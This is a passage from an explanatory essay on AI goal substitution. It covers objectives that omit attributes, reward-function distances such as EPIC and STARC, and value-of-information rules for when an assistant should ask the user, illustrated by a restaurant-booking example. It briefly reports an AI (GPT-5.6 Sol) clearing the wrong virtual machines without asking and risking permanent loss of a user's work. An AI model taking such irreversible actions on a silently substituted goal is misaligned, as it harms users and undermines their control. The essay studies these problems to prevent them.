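Neth proposes a simpler condition, that the robot's objective omits some attribute and reducing that attribute to its minimum would be worse than the current situation, whatever else improved. A robot pursuing that objective must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The £500 reservation fits this condition well, since no table is worth emptying the host's bank account.

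Including every attribute isn't enough either if the machine trades them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals it serves and customers' satisfaction. If it weighs the two wrongly, it can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper also describes two trains at a junction, where an agent can leave the switches in four positions. The agent's values match people's exactly for three of them, but it ranks the fourth, which causes a crash, above all the others. These results prove only that such agents are possible, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples are not very natural.

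*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect objective can still improve on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the attributes the objective leaves out and letting the person revise the objective as the work proceeds. A booking assistant could do both by changing only the hour and checking with the host before changing anything else, such as the price. Neth replies that holding an attribute constant may require measuring it, and people often leave attributes out because they are hard to measure. This is less of a problem for prices than for wellbeing.

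### Comparing reward functions directly

Researchers can compare a machine's reward function directly with a person's. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that closely resembles goal substitution. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

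Gleave and colleagues developed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which can detect this error in advance. It has two steps:

1. Remove *potential shaping*, which means bonuses for progress that don't change which behaviour is best.
2. Correlate the two functions' rewards over a chosen range of situations. If the correlation is $\rho$, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

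The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Suppose the user's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the agent's are 2, 0 and 1. A single choice has no progress bonuses to remove, so the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5.

EPIC limits the agent's *regret*, which is how much reward the user loses because the agent pursued its own reward function:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

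$\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the user's rewards, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. $K$ is large if the best behaviour under either reward function leads to situations that the comparison hardly covered. Like $L\,d$, this bound is a constant times a distance, and the constant can be too large for the bound to be useful. With $\gamma=0.95$, the constant is $320K$ times the size of the rewards. If the comparison included few fully booked restaurants, $K$ would be large just when the agent needed a substitute.

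*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also compares rewards in situations that can't occur, where a learned reward function is often inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for what each action can lead to.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) went further with a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. These distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low exactly when the distance is small. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, while a comparable version of STARC had 0.86. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare reward functions when data covers few of the possible changes from one situation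 to another.

STARC distances depend on what is possible in a particular environment. If every action led to a table at Lucia, any two reward functions would be at distance zero, even if they ranked the alternatives in opposite orders. Someone would have to recalculate the distance once Lucia was full. EPIC doesn't depend on what is possible, so it may be better for planning substitutions ahead, even though it predicted regret less accurately.

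These measures support the view that the loss from substituting one goal for another matters more than how similar the goals are. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares two ways for a robot to choose questions about what someone prefers. One is meant to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences, and the other to avoid serious mistakes. In a driving simulation, the second method estimated the person's preference weights less accurately but found equally good routes. Similarly, a booking assistant doesn't need to know which of two restaurants a host prefers if the host would never choose either.

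But measuring loss requires the person's reward function, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. A host, for example, can't score every possible dinner. A human-like similarity structure may help the machine learn the reward function from fewer answers, as SIRL did with robot movements. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) also found that models with more human-like representations learned human values more efficiently and took fewer harmful actions while learning. Similarity is therefore useful for learning what a person wants, but loss is the better test of whether the machine has learned it.

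### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure what the person wants can ask, but questions take time and attention. Let $\theta$ be the person's intent and $b(\theta)$ the probability that the assistant gives it. If the assistant acts now, it should choose the alternative $a$ with the lowest expected loss:

$$E_{\text{act}}=\min_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\text{loss}(a,\theta)$$

If it asks first, it can choose a different alternative for each possible answer $y$, using its updated probabilities $b_y$:

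$$E_{\text{ask}}=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a\sum_\theta b_y(\theta)\,\text{loss}(a,\theta)$$

With a question that costs $c$, it should ask when

$$E_{\text{act}}>c+E_{\text{ask}}$$

The assistant can always ignore the answer, so $E_{\text{ask}}$ is never higher than $E_{\text{act}}$. The difference between them is the most a question is worth.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the dinner is for a birthday and a 40% chance that it is for small children. Booking Lucia at nine would mean a loss of 10 points for the birthday host or 80 for the parents. Booking the other restaurant at seven would mean a loss of 70 or 5. If the assistant acts now, it should book Lucia at nine, with an expected loss of $0.6\times10+0.4\times80=38$. If it learns the reason first, the expected loss is $0.6\times10+0.4\times5=8$, so asking is worth up to 30 points. The table shows how this value changes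 with the circumstances.

| Situation | Loss from acting now | Loss after asking | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with no chance to correct the booking | 38 | 8 | 30 |
| The assistant is 95% sure it is a birthday | 13.5 | 9.75 | 3.75 |
| A third restaurant would cost either group only 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| The assistant reports the booking at once, and changing it costs 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
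| The same, but with a lost deposit worth 50 | 30 | 8 | 22 |

In the third row, the assistant is just as unsure about the reason for the dinner as in the first, but it matters much less. An assistant that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold would treat the two cases alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a form of this rule with fixed thresholds and other methods in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. With a language model estimating the probabilities, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

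The last two rows depend on what happens after a substitution. An assistant that makes a booking without asking and reports it straight away has still substituted silently, but this may be nearly as good as proposing the booking if the person can easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds such corrections into a method called REVOIR. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, REVOIR often estimated no benefit from asking first. When they couldn't, it asked when the expected benefit was high enough. In a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

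Substituting a goal without asking is much harder to justify if the assistant doesn't report it or the person can't reverse it. GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the wrong virtual machines and risked permanently losing someone's work, when the user could have answered a question in seconds. Some people also mind not having a say, even if they like the result, and the assistant should count that as part of the loss.

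The burden of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides it into the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay to the task. An agent that has other work to do while it waits may be better off asking early. It can also look for the answer itself, for example in the host's emails, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the emails mention the reason for the dinner, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 14% chance if both fail. When several agents share one person's attention, a question from one can also delay a more urgent question from another. In simulations, the paper's method for coordinating the agents reduced the total burden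 by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

All these calculations use the assistant's own estimates of loss, which have the same weakness as its distances. In the example with twenty unsuitable restaurants, the assistant that has measured one restaurant's distance as 1 expects to lose 10 points. If asking a question loses 15 points, it won't ask, and the host loses 60. Asking would have led to Lucia at nine, for a total loss of 35. Because the assistant decides whether to ask based on the option that looks best, selection makes it ask too seldom. More reasoning may not correct this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.
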